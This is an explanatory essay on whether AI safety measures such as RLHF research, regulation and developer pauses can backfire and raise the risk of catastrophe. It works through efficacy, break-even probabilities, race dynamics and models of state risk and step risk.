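# Can AI safety measures raise the risk of catastrophe?

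## What does it mean for a safety measure to raise the risk of catastrophe?

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers who worried about advanced AI developed preference training (also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to make it do what people want. Critics say the method turned language models into products, set off a commercial boom and so brought dangerous AI closer. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers, replies in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that others would increasingly have done the same work anyway, and that safety research accounts for only a small part of AI progress.

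The dispute is an example of a broader worry that efforts to make AI safe can make disaster more likely. Many of the people who raise this worry already believe that AI could lead to disaster. They disagree about how particular efforts have changed the risk.

### Developers, safety research and the race

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main input is compute, meaning chips, data centers and the electricity to run them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), divides a developer's compute among serving customers, capability research to increase what models can do, and safety research to make them less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so using more for one leaves less for the others. In Gan's illustrative scenario, half the compute goes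 to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

Safety measures can include research, laws, the founding of a company that means to behave better than its rivals, and decisions to wait. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting misuse, hidden functions or goals that nobody intended), alignment (making the system less dishonest or less inclined to seek power, for example) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the institutions around the system). An example of a decision to wait came in November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

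Catastrophe here means an outcome of AI development as bad as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a similar term, "existential risk", for a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Other writers count much less severe outcomes as catastrophes, and claims about those outcomes may not apply to catastrophe as defined here.

A race is competition in which developers gain by being first and therefore have reason to spend less on safety. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) stress in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that this pressure can lead to unsafe deployment even when that is in nobody's interest. Gan's model shows how this can happen. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize, and it alone gets that advantage. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out what every lab stands to gain, but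 each lab counts only its own share of the danger when deciding how fast to go. Gan applies the model to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and assumes, based on an outside scenario, that three racing labs would cover it in 18 months. A common rule on how much compute goes into capability research would extend this to 69 months. Because the 18 months is an assumption, the model explains a fast race more than it predicts one.

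People who have worked inside the companies describe the same pressure. Joe Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety." Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026, key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that month that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then explain that they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, 2026).

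### Efficacy, and four results that people confuse

Efficacy is the proportion by which a measure lowers the probability of catastrophe, compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the measure:

efficacy = (probability without the measure − probability with it) ÷ probability without it

Gan's scenario supplies a worked case. Racing labs there face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A rule that made every lab put a quarter of its compute into safety would bring this down to 53.6 percent, an efficacy of about 29 percent. The common rule on capability research would bring it to 4.1 percent, an efficacy of about 95 percent. (The 75 percent is again a scenario input and not an estimate of the real danger.)

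Efficacy can also be zero or negative. A measure with negative efficacy backfires, meaning that it raises the probability of catastrophe. The following figures are invented and assume a 10 percent probability of catastrophe without the measure.

| Result | Probability with the measure | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| The measure works at an acceptable cost | 8% | 20% |
| The measure does nothing | 10% | 0% |
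| The measure works but costs too much | 9.9% | 1% |
| The measure backfires | 11% | −10% |

Critics of a safety measure often confuse the three bad results, which call for different responses. A measure that costs too much might become worthwhile if someone found a cheaper version, or if catastrophe turned out to be likelier than people thought. A measure that backfires would be a bad idea even if it were free, and if it raises the risk by a given proportion, it does more harm when the risk is already high.

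Whether a safety measure is useless depends on which of its effects are counted and on what people would have done without it. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model the accord does nothing to slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could nonetheless lower the risk by improving safety work. A fruitless project backfires if it occupies researchers who would otherwise have spent those years on something that worked, because the probability of catastrophe ends up higher than it would have been.

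The clearest argument that safety measures can do more harm than good comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024). In *AI Safety*, they imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so a fall that would have broken a few bones may now kill her. The same reasoning applies to AI if a safety failure is bound to happen, if a failure does more damage the more powerful the AI is at the time, and if safety measures delay the first failure until the AI is more powerful. They do not apply the argument to safety in general, since sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, does not obviously make the instruments more dangerous later.

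The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is bound to happen. If AI safety might succeed, safety measures could help it do so, just as chalk helps a climber who might reach the top. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can succeed, because near-perfect safety requires fine control and damage requires none, but they can't prove this forecast. They also define failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which is terrible but far short of catastrophe. The conclusion that safety measures raise the probability of catastrophe therefore needs a further premise, that a postponed failure is more likely to be one from which humanity cannot recover.

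All of these judgments depend on getting the counterfactual right. AI may well be more dangerous five years after a law passes than on the day it passed, because the models have improved. The law has backfired only if the danger would have grown less without it. The same reasoning applies to work that others would have done. If a second team would have developed preference training a year later, the first team is responsible only for the difference that year made. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a safety-minded critique of Christiano, calls it a dangerous argument that advancing capabilities matters little when others are about to do the same. The objection is fair, because a year can matter. One commenter on Christiano's post wrote, "Doing things sooner matters a lot." On this view, the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to change when things happen,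 and judging that work still requires an estimate of how large the change was.

### Routes to backfire

Most of the arguments that a safety measure has backfired, or will, follow one of five routes.

- Capability spillover: progress in capabilities that results from work done for safety. A researcher sets out to make a model more truthful and succeeds by making it more accurate, which also makes it better at tasks that have nothing to do with safety.
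- Commercial usefulness: a safety method makes a model easier to sell, and the revenue pays for stronger models. Preference training is the usual example.
- An added competitor: people who distrust the existing developers found a careful one, and the older companies speed up so as not to lose to it.
- Risk compensation or false reassurance: people take more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer, or merely makes it seem so. A developer holds back a model that it thinks has a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe, then releases it once safety work has cut the figure to 4 percent.
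- Displacement by regulation: one country limits the training of powerful models, and a developer moves the work to a country with no limits and less oversight.

The list is not complete. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) adds, among other things, that governance work could raise the risk of conflict between great powers and that activism could turn people against AI safety.

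The first three routes work mostly by speeding up the development of powerful AI. They count as backfire only if faster development is more dangerous, which needs a separate argument. Risk compensation and displacement can do harm at any speed, since risk compensation changes which systems people release and displacement changes who builds them.

The example of risk compensation also shows why efficacy has to refer to the overall probability of catastrophe. The safety work cut the danger of releasing the model by four fifths, which an engineer could fairly call a success. But without that work, the developer would not have released the model at all, so there would have been no danger from its release. *When is AI safety research harmful* makes this argument, and adds that we have reason to expect the developer to set its threshold for acceptable risk too high, because those who decide on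 deployment do not bear the full harm of an extinction.

The effect of adding a competitor is less certain than the example suggests. In Gan's model, adding labs makes each lab race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. A policy that narrows the gap between existing rivals can do similar harm. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who must trade safety against performance. When that trade-off is steep, subsidies that narrow the gap lead developers to cut corners on safety.

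### Gross harm and net harm

A measure can add risk by one route and still reduce risk overall. Gross harm is the risk that a measure adds by a particular route. Net harm is any risk left over when all the risk the measure removes is subtracted from all the risk it adds. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, as in the invented example earlier, and a measure prevents failures worth three percentage points but adds one point through its effect on rivals. The probability falls to 8 percent. Critics who say the measure intensified the race are correct, but it was still worth having on safety grounds. If the rivals' reaction had added four points instead, the probability would have risen to 11 percent and the measure would have backfired.

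People easily confuse having a harmful effect with being harmful overall. One critic, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that early work on preference training was neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because it advanced capabilities. The reply was that such a negative effect "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects". Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does make the distinction. Asked what was bad about effective altruism's influence on AI, he immediately named Anthropic and the movement's ties to it, but he thinks, with great uncertainty, that the movement's net effect on existential risk from AI was probably positive. Schmied is about 60 percent confident that safety work so far has done more good than harm, and holds that estimate loosely.

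Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends his company by arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so a careful builder can reduce them. Constantin (2026) reports one of Amodei's examples in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, which is that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. The delay is evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show whether that benefit outweighs any haste Anthropic's presence added to the race, which is what matters for the overall risk.

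The opposite mistake is to treat an improvement on one safety test as proof of a net benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of training a model to satisfy its users. The model produces less toxic language, which is a common test of safety, but it also gets better at reasoning and coding because users like clever assistants. The researchers want developers to measure safety and capabilities side by side, and they say that most organizations currently rely on intuition. Measuring both would be an improvement, but neither score is a probability of catastrophe, and estimating that probability from the scores would still take judgment.

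### Who raises the worry

Safety researchers usually aim to do safety work better or do it somewhere else. Hendrycks and Mazeika want projects that improve safety without improving general capabilities. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, an independent evaluator, and calls for transparency and outside checks. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) tells staff that safety efforts at these companies are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledges that insiders have access and information that outsiders lack.

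Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, present their argument as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They ask advocates of safety measures to say which premise they reject. Gan, an economist, compares policies and finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs.

Opponents of regulation also use this worry, saying that a country should not bind its own companies with strict rules because less careful developers abroad would take the lead. Bengio describes the American version, in which China must not be first to build AI that improves itself, and rejects it, arguing that neither country is prepared to build such systems safely. But the same worry can also support regulation. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of catastrophe) argues that without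 laws, only cautious labs adopt new safeguards, which slow them down and let reckless labs pull ahead. It recommends spending more on lobbying and policy work, if necessary with money from research budgets, so that the same rules bind everyone. The post concedes that the link between caution and slowness is perhaps its weakest premise, and Schmied thinks events have somewhat falsified a similar worry, now that Anthropic has taken the lead.

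## How does a chance of backfire change the break-even calculation?

Supporters of more spending on AI safety often argue that a catastrophe would do so much harm that even a small chance of one justifies a large effort. The Stanford economist Charles Jones told Gilson (2026) that people don't need to believe the probability is 90 percent before acting, because 1 percent is enough to justify economically large measures. This argument depends on the assumption that the measures work. If they might make catastrophe more likely, the same high stakes can be a reason not to take them.

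The break-even probability is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which a measure's expected benefit covers its cost. The expected benefit is the average benefit over the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and analysts of counterterrorism use the same method because they don't know how likely an attack is. They calculate how likely it would have to be for, say, a stronger cockpit barrier to pay for itself, and leave officials to judge whether the real probability is higher.

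### The formula with and without backfire

Call the probability of catastrophe p, the loss it would cause V, and the cost of the measure C. A measure with efficacy e lowers p by that proportion, so it prevents an expected loss of p × V × e. Setting this equal to C and solving for p gives:

break-even p = C ÷ (V × e)

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and is certain to cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 percent, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The measure breaks even at a 0.1 percent probability of catastrophe, because the expected loss is then $100 billion, and a tenth of that equals the measure's $10 billion cost.

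Now suppose the measure might backfire. With probability 1 − q it cuts p by a fraction r, and with probability q it raises p by a fraction h. Its expected efficacy is:

e = (1 − q) × r − q × h

If r and h are both 10 percent and q is 0.3, the expected gain is 7 percent and the expected harm is 3 percent, which leaves an efficacy of 4 percent. The break-even probability rises from 0.1 to 0.25 percent.

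On these figures, a 30 percent chance of making things worse would change few people's decisions. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts an estimate in that range would still think the measure worth far more than it costs. The chance of backfire, q, becomes a problem as it gets close to one half.

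| Chance of backfire (q) | Expected efficacy | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 0.25% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.45 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.49 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | none |

At q = 0.5 the expected gain and the expected harm cancel out, so there is nothing to set against the cost.

A chance that a measure does nothing also raises the break-even probability, but unlike a chance of backfire, it can't turn a measure that helps on average into one that harms. If the same measure has a 97 percent chance of having no effect, and the 30 percent chance of backfire applies only in the remaining cases, its expected efficacy falls from 4 percent to 0.12 percent. The break-even probability then rises to about 8.3 percent, which makes the measure hard to justify at its price.

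### A limit that higher stakes cannot move

Expected efficacy reaches zero when (1 − q) × r = q × h. Collecting the terms in q gives r = q × (r + h), so the limit is:

q = r ÷ (r + h)

If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the limit is 50 percent. If the harm would be three times as large, h = 3r and the limit falls to r ÷ 4r, or 25 percent. Beyond the limit, no probability of catastrophe justifies the measure, even if it is free. (A measure that costs money fails slightly sooner, because p cannot exceed 100 percent. In the $10 billion example this happens at q = 0.4995.)

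The harm from a backfire could easily be larger than the benefit from success. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire in AI safety, includes an example from Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic. People get excited about a new alignment method and use it instead of another approach, but it fails where the other would have worked. If the new method could only have been slightly better than the old one, its success would have gained little, while its failure loses everything the old one would have achieved.

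The limit doesn't depend on V or C, so people can agree on it even if they disagree about how much preventing extinction is worth. Estimates of that worth differ. Jones values an American life ten years from now at $7.5 million, based on the figures US agencies use. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates that US spending on asteroid defense implies a value of only about $0.75 million per life. Counting only the 340 million people in the United States, the loss from extinction is about $2,550 trillion on Jones's value and $255 trillion on the asteroid value. With r = h = 10 percent and q = 0.3, the $10 billion measure breaks even when the risk of extinction is about 0.01 percent on Jones's value and 0.1 percent on the asteroid value. At q = 0.5, it doesn't break even on either value.

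When e is negative, higher stakes strengthen the case against the measure. In the example, e is −2 percent at q = 0.6. For a loss of $100 trillion, the measure then adds $20 billion in expected losses to its $10 billion cost if p is 1 percent, and $200 billion if p is 10 percent.

The formula counts a catastrophe caused and a catastrophe prevented as equally important, which some people reject. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The riskier one is less likely to have any effect and less certain to help, but has a larger expected effect. If effects are long-lasting, the riskier project is roughly ten times as cost-effective as the conservative one by expected value alone. If the more pessimistic estimates of each project's effects get a lot of extra weight, the riskier project becomes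 worse than doing nothing, while the conservative one keeps about the same score. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the comparison is weak evidence about any real project, but it shows that a cautious donor may want q to be well below the limit.

### Why risk and efficacy cannot be averaged separately

So far p and e have each been a single number. When someone is unsure about both, multiplying the average p by the average e can give the wrong answer about whether a measure helps at all.

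Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent and a measure would cut it by a fifth. In the other, the probability is 50 percent and the same measure would raise it by a twentieth.

| | Probability without the measure | Efficacy | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer world | 1% | +20% | −0.2 points |
| More dangerous world | 50% | −5% | +2.5 points |
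| Average | 25.5% | +7.5% | +1.15 points |

The measure raises the risk by 1.15 percentage points on average, even though multiplying the average probability by the average efficacy suggests that it lowers the risk by about 1.9 points. That estimate is wrong because the measure works well in the world where there is little danger and does harm in the world where there is a great deal.

The general rule comes from statistics:

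average of (p × e) = (average p × average e) + covariance of p and e

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. Here the covariance between efficacy and risk is about −3.06 percentage points, because efficacy is low where risk is high, and this outweighs the apparent gain of 1.9 points. Measuring efficacy on the overall probability of catastrophe avoids the mistake. That probability rises from 25.5 to 26.65 percent, so the measure's efficacy is about −4.5 percent, even though its efficacies in the two worlds average +7.5 percent.

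With these figures, the measure raises the expected risk whenever the dangerous world has a probability above about 7.4 percent. At that threshold, its average efficacy is still around 18 percent, so it would look successful to anyone who did not check which world it fails in.

Separate averages can also understate a measure's benefit. If the two efficacies are swapped, the measure backfires in the safe world and cuts the risk by a fifth in the dangerous one. The averages stay the same, so the estimated gain is still 1.9 points, but the true gain is almost 5.

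### Why efficacy might fall or rise with risk

Efficacy may fall as risk rises because the difficulty of alignment affects both. If it is very hard to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended, catastrophe is more likely and the methods for preventing it are more likely to fail. Similarly, Cappelen and colleagues think the weak points that limit safety mechanisms also limit efforts to repair damage after an AI system has begun to cause it, however hard people try. They acknowledge that this alone only makes the repairs less effective, so it would bring efficacy towards zero without making it negative.

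A measure can backfire in the dangerous world only if it also changes what people do. Wei Dai argues in *Quotes* that company leaders can recognize some safety problems and are unlikely to release a system until those problems appear solved. Other problems are hard to see, so leaders may release the system without solving them. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the hidden ones. This does little harm if the hidden problems are minor, but if they are severe, the safety work raises a risk that was already high.

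A measure can have lower efficacy where risk is higher, even if it never does harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start. The policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a high-risk scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in a lower-risk one, so its efficacy is 32 percent in the first and 44 percent in the second. These differ because the probability of catastrophe in the model is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the danger accumulated over time. The policy cuts H by a little under half in both scenarios, but in the high-risk one the remaining danger still makes catastrophe about as likely as not. If the two scenarios were equally likely, multiplying average risk by average efficacy would give a reduction of 19 percentage points, slightly more than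 the true 17.5. The serious errors arise when a measure reduces risk in some scenarios and increases it in others.

The opposite link is also plausible. Risk may be high because developers are careless, in which case simple precautions could do a lot of good. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky rates humanity's handling of advanced AI close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, yet lists 39 worthwhile projects and argues that companies can get large safety benefits without giving up much. In a world that neglects such projects, p is high and so is each project's e. Karnofsky has a financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders, and so has an interest in the view that a company can be both safe and competitive. The reasoning doesn't depend on that view, though, only on there being useful precautions that people have not yet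 taken.

Which link is stronger probably depends on why the risk is high. If the technical problem is hard, a new alignment technique may do little or give false comfort. If companies are ignoring precautions that work, a rule requiring those precautions should do the most good where companies are most reckless. People who agree that p is 50 percent can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a particular measure would help.

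Efficacy also depends on p if a measure adds a fixed amount of risk instead of an amount proportional to the existing risk. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in a passage reproduced in *Quotes* that many ways of preventing a loss of control over AI concentrate power in fewer hands. Suppose such a measure cuts the risk of losing control by 10 percent but adds 0.1 percentage points of risk that a small group seizes power permanently, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control is 50 percent, the measure removes 5 points and adds 0.1. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it removes 0.01 points and still adds 0.1, so it nearly doubles the total. The measure does more good than harm only if the original risk is above 1 percent. Wiblin says that similarly informed people put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent,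 a range that includes values on both sides of that threshold.

The choice of forecast can also determine whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the benefits of faster scientific progress against the chance that it lets terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner. If there is no danger to civilization, the gains in health and income outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percent to annual mortality. Once extinction is included, the answer depends on the forecast used. Specialists' estimates of the annual extinction risk are about 140 times those of superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting. With the specialists' estimates, faster science does more harm than good in one version of the model if one values the future at more than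 100 years of present welfare, a threshold that is vastly higher with the superforecasters' estimates.

Whether a project helps or backfires can also be correlated with how much is at stake. The research organization Rethink Priorities built a cost-effectiveness model in which projects to reduce AI risk have a real chance of raising it. The model draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, the expected value of the work might be hugely negative, because the most would be lost in those futures. It knows of no particular reason to expect this correlation. But even without it, the estimated value of a project still swings between positive and negative after 150,000 simulated outcomes, and takes billions to stabilize.

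### How Jones treats effectiveness

Jones's paper asks how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. The main calculation counts only people alive today and gives no weight to future generations. If δ0 is the risk without any spending, spending x lowers it to:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × exp(−αx)

φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent, an efficacy of about a third.

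Jones assumes that safety spending can be wasted but can't raise the risk. The share of the risk that spending can remove varies between 0 and 100 percent, and the part of that share that spending a year's GDP would remove varies between 0 and 99 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is zero in 33.1 percent of cases. Gilson attributes the zeros to cases where the risk is negligible or the efforts would be ineffective.

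Jones's equation can easily include a chance of backfire. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that spending raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. The expected reduction is proportional to φ, so this has the same effect as lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.2 (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5). For that value, Jones reports a best budget of 5.9 percent of GDP, which is more than 60 percent lower than without backfire but still very large. The best budget falls to zero when the chance of backfire is a little under 40 percent. It reaches zero before the expected reduction in risk does, at 50 percent, because a small expected reduction doesn't justify spending on this scale.

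Adding negative values to the simulations would not be enough. Each simulation finds the best budget for a society that already knows how effective its spending will be. A society that knew its spending would backfire would spend nothing, so these cases would enter the average as zeros. If 30 percent of the simulations were replaced in this way, the average budget would fall from 8.1 to about 5.7 percent of GDP, without any allowance for the harm done by a society that spent the money in ignorance. Governments must choose a budget before they know which case they are in. (They might learn more before spending everything, which has a value of its own.)

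Other estimates of what safety is worth depend just as much on efficacy. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask what society should pay to remove the risk completely, an efficacy of 100 percent. They find that it should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and conclude that the world is investing far too little in safety. Because their figure is for complete protection, it supports spending more on the available measures only if those measures work well enough.

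Economists commenting on Jones's paper have pointed to ways that the effectiveness of safety spending could turn negative. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions whether investment in safety can be separated from the intensity of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. Safety spending that speeds up development could then add to the risk it is meant to reduce. Chevalier is concerned that if the United States accepts costly limits on AI, countries that more urgently want the economic benefits may respond in ways that increase the risk. Jones's model can't capture this response because it has a single representative person who decides for everyone.

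## If a safety measure speeds up AI, does it raise the risk?

Critics who blame a safety measure for speeding up AI usually assume that faster progress is more dangerous. This is plausible, but people who expect AI to be very dangerous disagree about it, and in some economic models faster progress lowers the risk.

The argument against speeding up AI is that people need time to prepare. Safety researchers learn by studying existing models, so if every new model arrives a month sooner, they have a month less to learn how to control it, and governments have a month less to prepare for it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, most of whom saw serious risks in AI that automates AI research. In 17 of the transcripts, researchers feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it,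 with regulation lagging behind.

Interviews can't show how much an extra month would help, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that extra time is valuable only if safety research produces more protection in that time. Otherwise, delay mostly means living with dangerous models for longer.

### The overhang argument

Christiano accepts that speeding up AI has a downside but thinks that slower progress later partly offsets it. If safety researchers had avoided preference training, he argues, they would have created an overhang, which is capability that existing hardware, models or methods allow but that nobody has yet developed. People would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

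For example, Christiano guesses that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring timelines forward by only half a year, because progress also depends on things that take time however impressive AI looks, such as making better chips, training people and building products. The other half year is regained later, when he thinks time is more valuable because the dangers are more obvious, people invest more in safety, and researchers can study models that resemble the dangerous ones. If a year then is worth two years now, the half year regained makes up for the year lost.

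The conclusion is sensitive to this guess. If the same advance brought timelines forward by nine months, only three months would be regained later, and later time would have to be worth four times as much as earlier time. Christiano thinks faster AI progress probably went from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, though overhangs make the harm smaller than it seems. He also says he may later decide that even the progress of 2023 did more good than harm.

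In Gan's 18-month scenario, part of an early delay or gain is also offset later. A lab that pauses for a year at the start finishes only 5.2 months late, because its compute keeps doubling every six months while it waits. By the same equations, a lab given a year's progress at the start would finish only about seven and a half months early, because it would reach each later stage with less compute. Both results assume that compute grows at the same rate whatever AI can do. If impressive models attract more investment in chips, less of the delay or gain is offset.

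### Does a head start compound?

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* objects that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering. For a few years, only a small group of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique. Once it became public, labs trained models to reason this way and the models became much more capable. On this view, the delay before the technique spread was useful because it slowed progress.

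One commenter replied that Christiano already agrees removing an overhang brings capabilities sooner, and disputes only whether the later benefit makes up for it. Another suggested that it clearly does if somebody is almost certain to remove the overhang anyway and removing it early has no further effects, such as attracting money or leading to new discoveries. These conditions are hard to meet. If an overhang were the only thing keeping people from building dangerous AI, removing it sooner would plainly be a mistake.

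The post's other objection is that early gains compound. It draws AI progress as an exponential curve and marks the point at which someone deploys the first lethal system. An early increase, described as slight, appears to bring that point much closer. A commenter noticed that the increase in the drawing is large, equal to a third to a half of all the time remaining.

The commenter also rejected the reasoning. Under plain exponential growth, capability C grows at a rate proportional to its current level:

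dC/dt = k × C

A discovery that raises C shifts the whole curve to the left by as much time as the field would otherwise have needed to make the same progress. The deadline comes earlier by exactly that amount, no matter how long the curve continues after the discovery.

A defender of the post gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20 percent a year. Suppose the field already has $20 billion growing at the same rate. After ten years, the extra $2 billion has grown to $12.4 billion, and the original $20 billion to about $124 billion. The dollar gap has widened, but the field is still 10 percent ahead of where it would have been without the discovery, or about six months of growth.

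This rejoinder holds even if growth isn't exponential. Whenever the pace of progress depends only on current capability, a jump in capability brings the deadline forward by just the time the same progress would otherwise have taken. The deadline moves by more than that if the jump also raises the pace, for instance by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away. It moves by less if progress has to wait for chips or trained people, as Christiano expects. Compounding therefore can't settle the dispute. That requires evidence of how investors and developers responded to the particular advance, in this case preference training.

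### State risk, step risk and safety knowledge

Knowing how far a measure brings AI forward still leaves the question of how much danger this adds. Gan's 2026 papers answer it with an equation for the hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

F is the capability of the most advanced model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the 18 months to 1 at the end.

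The first term, h(F), is state risk, the danger of having a model of that capability in the world. It builds up while the model is in use, because the model has another chance each month to act against its developers' intentions. The second term is step risk, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In this term, dF/dt is the speed at which capability rises, and k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained. Doubling the speed doubles the step risk per month but halves the number of months, so the total step risk for a given gain in capability stays the same. Gan takes the distinction between state risk and step risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Other writers call step risk "transition risk".

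S is safety knowledge, the stock of methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models. It scales down both state risk and step risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), as in the other papers, knowledge gained from today's models keeps protecting people from later, stronger ones. Without any safety knowledge, state and step risk at the end of the scenario would each be about 2.8 a month, or 5.6 together. (A hazard rate is not a probability, so it can exceed 1.) Eighteen months of safety research add about 1.55 units of knowledge, which multiplies the combined rate by exp(−1.55), or about 0.21, and brings it down to 1.2 a month. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe over a full month would be 70 percent.

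Faster development therefore reduces state risk by shortening the time people spend at each level of capability, but it also means they reach each level with less safety knowledge, which increases both state risk and step risk. Speed affects total step risk only through this loss of knowledge. In this model, faster development would make AI safer if safety knowledge came automatically with capability instead of building up over time.

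### How much danger a lost week adds

In Gan's calibration, safety research at its usual share of compute adds 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, or about 0.02 a week. If a safety measure brings every later capability forward by a week, there is 0.02 units less safety knowledge when each new model arrives. Later hazard is then about 2 percent higher, since exp(0.02) is about 1.02. To make up for the lost week of research, the measure has to cut later hazard by about 2 percent through its own effect on safety, before counting any reduction in state risk.

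For longer speed-ups, the required cut grows quickly:

| Time by which AI comes forward | Cut in later hazard needed to break even | If safety research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2% | 1% |
| 1 month | 8% | 4% |
| 3 months | 23% | 12% |
| 6 months | 40% | 23% |
| 1 year | 64% | 40% |

A safety technique could plausibly justify speeding up AI by a week, but it could justify speeding it up by a year only if it removed almost two thirds of the danger that followed.

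The speed-up also avoids a week of state risk, but that risk is very small early in the scenario. Total hazard over the 18 months is about 1.39, which corresponds to the scenario's 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Losing a week of safety research at the start adds about 0.028 to the total, and avoiding a week with the first, fairly safe model removes about 0.0005. The probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 75.7 percent. If every hazard were smaller and the probability started at 10 percent, the same speed-up would raise it to about 10.2 percent.

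After month 15.9, the effect reverses, and finishing the remaining development sooner lowers the total risk. This is because the current model is already dangerous and little danger is left for new knowledge to reduce. The result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger stops at the end of the 18 months. If it continues, knowledge gained late could still reduce a lot of danger.

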